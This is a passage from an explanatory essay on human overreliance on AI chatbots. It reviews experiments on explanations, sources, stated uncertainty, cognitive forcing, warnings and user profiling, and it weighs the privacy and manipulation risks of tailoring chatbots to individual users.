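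Another worry is that long-term users will lose skills they no longer practise, such as judging evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that documented harms are often isolated cases, but they attribute this partly to poor measures of overreliance and argue that waiting for proof would be unwise. They are right that experiments lasting a few minutes can't rule out harm over several years. But such experiments also can't show that making chatbots less humanlike would prevent that harm, since people may lose a skill just as quickly by relying on an accurate but impersonal one.

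### Changes measured on both kinds of error

Some design changes have clearer effects. The table shows how often people followed an AI's right and wrong answers with and without each change. The figures include people who would have reached the same answer alone, and the tasks differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
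| Adding an explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Adding sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Adding both | 67% → 80% | 78% → 77% |
| Expressing uncertainty in the first person | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| Encouraging people to think first | about 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% |

The first three rows come from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Explanations made people follow both its right and wrong answers more often, while sources helped them tell the two apart.

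The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Theta's users got 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 51% with sources and explanations. If Theta had been right 75% of the time and people had responded the same way, they would have got about 63% right with sources alone and 66% with both. An explanation can therefore increase overreliance and still improve people's accuracy if the chatbot is usually right.

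Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click. Those who clicked may simply have been more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Invented ones could make a wrong answer more convincing to people who never open them.

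Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. People followed 70% of the wrong answers that contradicted themselves and 83% of those with a consistent explanation. For example, one wrong answer from Theta had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the right answers contained contradictions, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have made people reject right answers. A company could apply this finding by having its chatbot answer the same question several times and showing users when the answers conflict.

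The figures for stated uncertainty come from an experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight medical questions. Most of the participants had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. They got 64% right when the AI never expressed uncertainty, and 73% when some of its answers began with wording like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". With impersonal wording such as "It's unclear, but", they got 68% right, and the increase from 64% could be due to chance. People without the AI got 74% right.

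The AI's expressions of doubt were a poor guide to which answers were wrong, but they still helped participants. Participants could search the web, and some said they did so when the AI seemed unsure. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study saw similar wording but mostly lacked a better source of answers, which may be why their decisions didn't improve. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which could be a drawback for users like Tom.

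More detailed uncertainty signals may help some users decide where to look. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered medical questions with a language model, and some versions marked uncertainty word by word. Some participants called the marks an "attention guide" that showed them what to check. Others didn't check because they trusted the AI, and many people checked often without any marks.

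### Making people think first

Designers can also make people think before they see or accept an AI's suggestion, a technique researchers call *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group saw the suggestion immediately.

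Cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed wrong AI suggestions from 64% to 48%. For meals with wrong suggestions, it raised how often they picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people without AI did so 49% of the time. The three versions of cognitive forcing didn't differ significantly, so this isn't evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% without cognitive forcing and 57% with it. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Without cognitive forcing, people picked the right ingredient for 8% of the meals where the AI was wrong and 56% of all meals, so they must have picked it for about 72% of the meals where the AI was right. The same calculation gives about 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing led people to reject more bad suggestions but also more good ones, and because good suggestions were three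 times as common, the two effects almost cancelled out.

When the AI was wrong, people also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction could therefore drop the ones that best protect people from errors.

A newer trial, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), found weaker effects. It gave people using AI to write either prompts about assumptions, "what if" questions, both or neither. People given the prompts about assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the AI's plans and drafts contained errors. But most differences in overreliance, and all differences in underreliance, were not statistically significant. The group without prompts had the highest rate of underreliance, so there was no sign that making people think causes them to reject good work.

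### Warnings and lessons

Adding a warning takes less work than redesigning answers, and many chatbots already display one. A 2026 paper in *Medical Education* reports in its title that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. More specific warnings seem to affect trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four more detailed messages about risk. People who received one of the detailed messages were less comfortable relying on language models for medical questions, relative to ordinary web search, than people who saw the generic disclaimer.

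That trial measured trust and confidence rather than mistakes, and as Tom's example shows, lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement. The messages also affected some uses more than others. Emotional companionship was the only task for which people preferred language models to traditional search regardless of which message they had seen, so warnings may have the least effect on the uses where critics worry about attachment.

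In the same trial, explaining how language models work had no significant effect on people's trust in the models (p = 0.071) or on their confidence in deciding when to rely on them. People who know less about AI tend to find it more magical, which is one reason many hope that AI literacy will protect users. But lessons could make a chatbot seem less magical without helping anyone spot a wrong answer.

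Teaching people about chatbots may also be the wrong remedy for emotional attachment. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026) describes how Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary reacted to ELIZA, a simple program he built in the 1960s to imitate a therapist. She had watched him build it for months, so she was under no illusion about what it was. Even so, she had typed only a few messages to it before she wanted him out of the room. The post argues that people's desires, rather than their ignorance, often cause the problem. The story can't show that teaching never helps, but it fits Guingrich and Graziano's finding that people who wanted company saw Replika as more human.

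Fan and colleagues' course seemed to make people less likely to comply with persuasive chatbots, but a good test of literacy training would give people both right and wrong advice afterwards. Otherwise, a course that only makes people suspicious of all advice could look like a success.

### Adapting to each user

Maria would benefit from a reason to doubt the chatbot more and Tom from a reason to doubt it less, so a system with this information could treat them differently. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve a decision, and using stricter versions for people who get less enjoyment from thinking.

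Their own data show how hard it is to choose the right people. Without cognitive forcing, people who enjoyed thinking followed 77% of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, compared with 50% for those who enjoyed it less, who more often made other mistakes. A system that expected people who enjoy thinking less to follow more bad advice would have given them the strictest version, even though the other group followed more of it.

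Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking, but that depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient to remove rose by 21 percentage points among people who enjoyed thinking and by 17 among the others. The difference was clearer when participants also had to choose the best replacement, with gains of 9 and 3 points. These figures are uncertain by several points, so they are weak evidence that the two groups need different designs.

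Watching what people do may work better than asking about their personality. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the study but was almost unrelated to personality traits, including enjoyment of thinking. A system could therefore start by treating everyone the same, then adapt to how each person uses its advice.

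*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study that looked for suitable warning signs. The 77 participants used a language model to do a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and the model gave them some plausible but false information. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs, consulted it repeatedly and skipped the step of understanding the task first.

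These habits don't always show overreliance. Someone who copies a paragraph from a chatbot that is nearly always right may just be saving time. A system can detect risky habits only if it can identify its doubtful answers. It can then label those answers for everyone, as in the example where accurate labels helped Maria and Tom equally. Adapting to the user helps further only if people respond differently to the same label.

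Mistakes in classifying users are also likely to be common. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 users rely on a chatbot too much, and a system correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. It would flag 160 people who rely on the chatbot too much and 160 who don't. If it warned all 320, half the warnings would go to the wrong people, some of whom might respond as Tom did and stop taking advice that was helping them.

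Learning who checks answers also threatens users' privacy, because a company has to record what they open, copy and ignore, perhaps over months of conversations about their health or relationships. The resulting profile could reveal that someone is lonely, gullible or bad at their job. Keeping the profile on the user's device would reduce the risk of leaks, and letting users see and correct it would help fix errors in how they are classified.

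A profile like this could also help a company or a criminal manipulate people by identifying those least likely to check a false claim or a paid recommendation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalised arguments were barely more persuasive than ordinary ones, but their chatbots used facts about people's views and backgrounds, not records of when people fail to check claims. Even an honest company has a reason to put more effort into encouraging a sceptic like Tom, which increases use of its product, than into making Maria more careful, which may reduce it.

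These risks are a reason to adapt a chatbot's behaviour to the answer before adapting it to the person. Without profiling anyone, a chatbot can express more doubt about a weak answer, link to a source that users can check, or ask them to think first when a mistake would be serious. Users could choose how often it interrupts them, though those who most need interruptions may turn them off. To justify collecting profiles, a company would have to show that tailoring these signals to each user prevents more mistakes than showing everyone the same ones, without making people like Tom reject more good advice.
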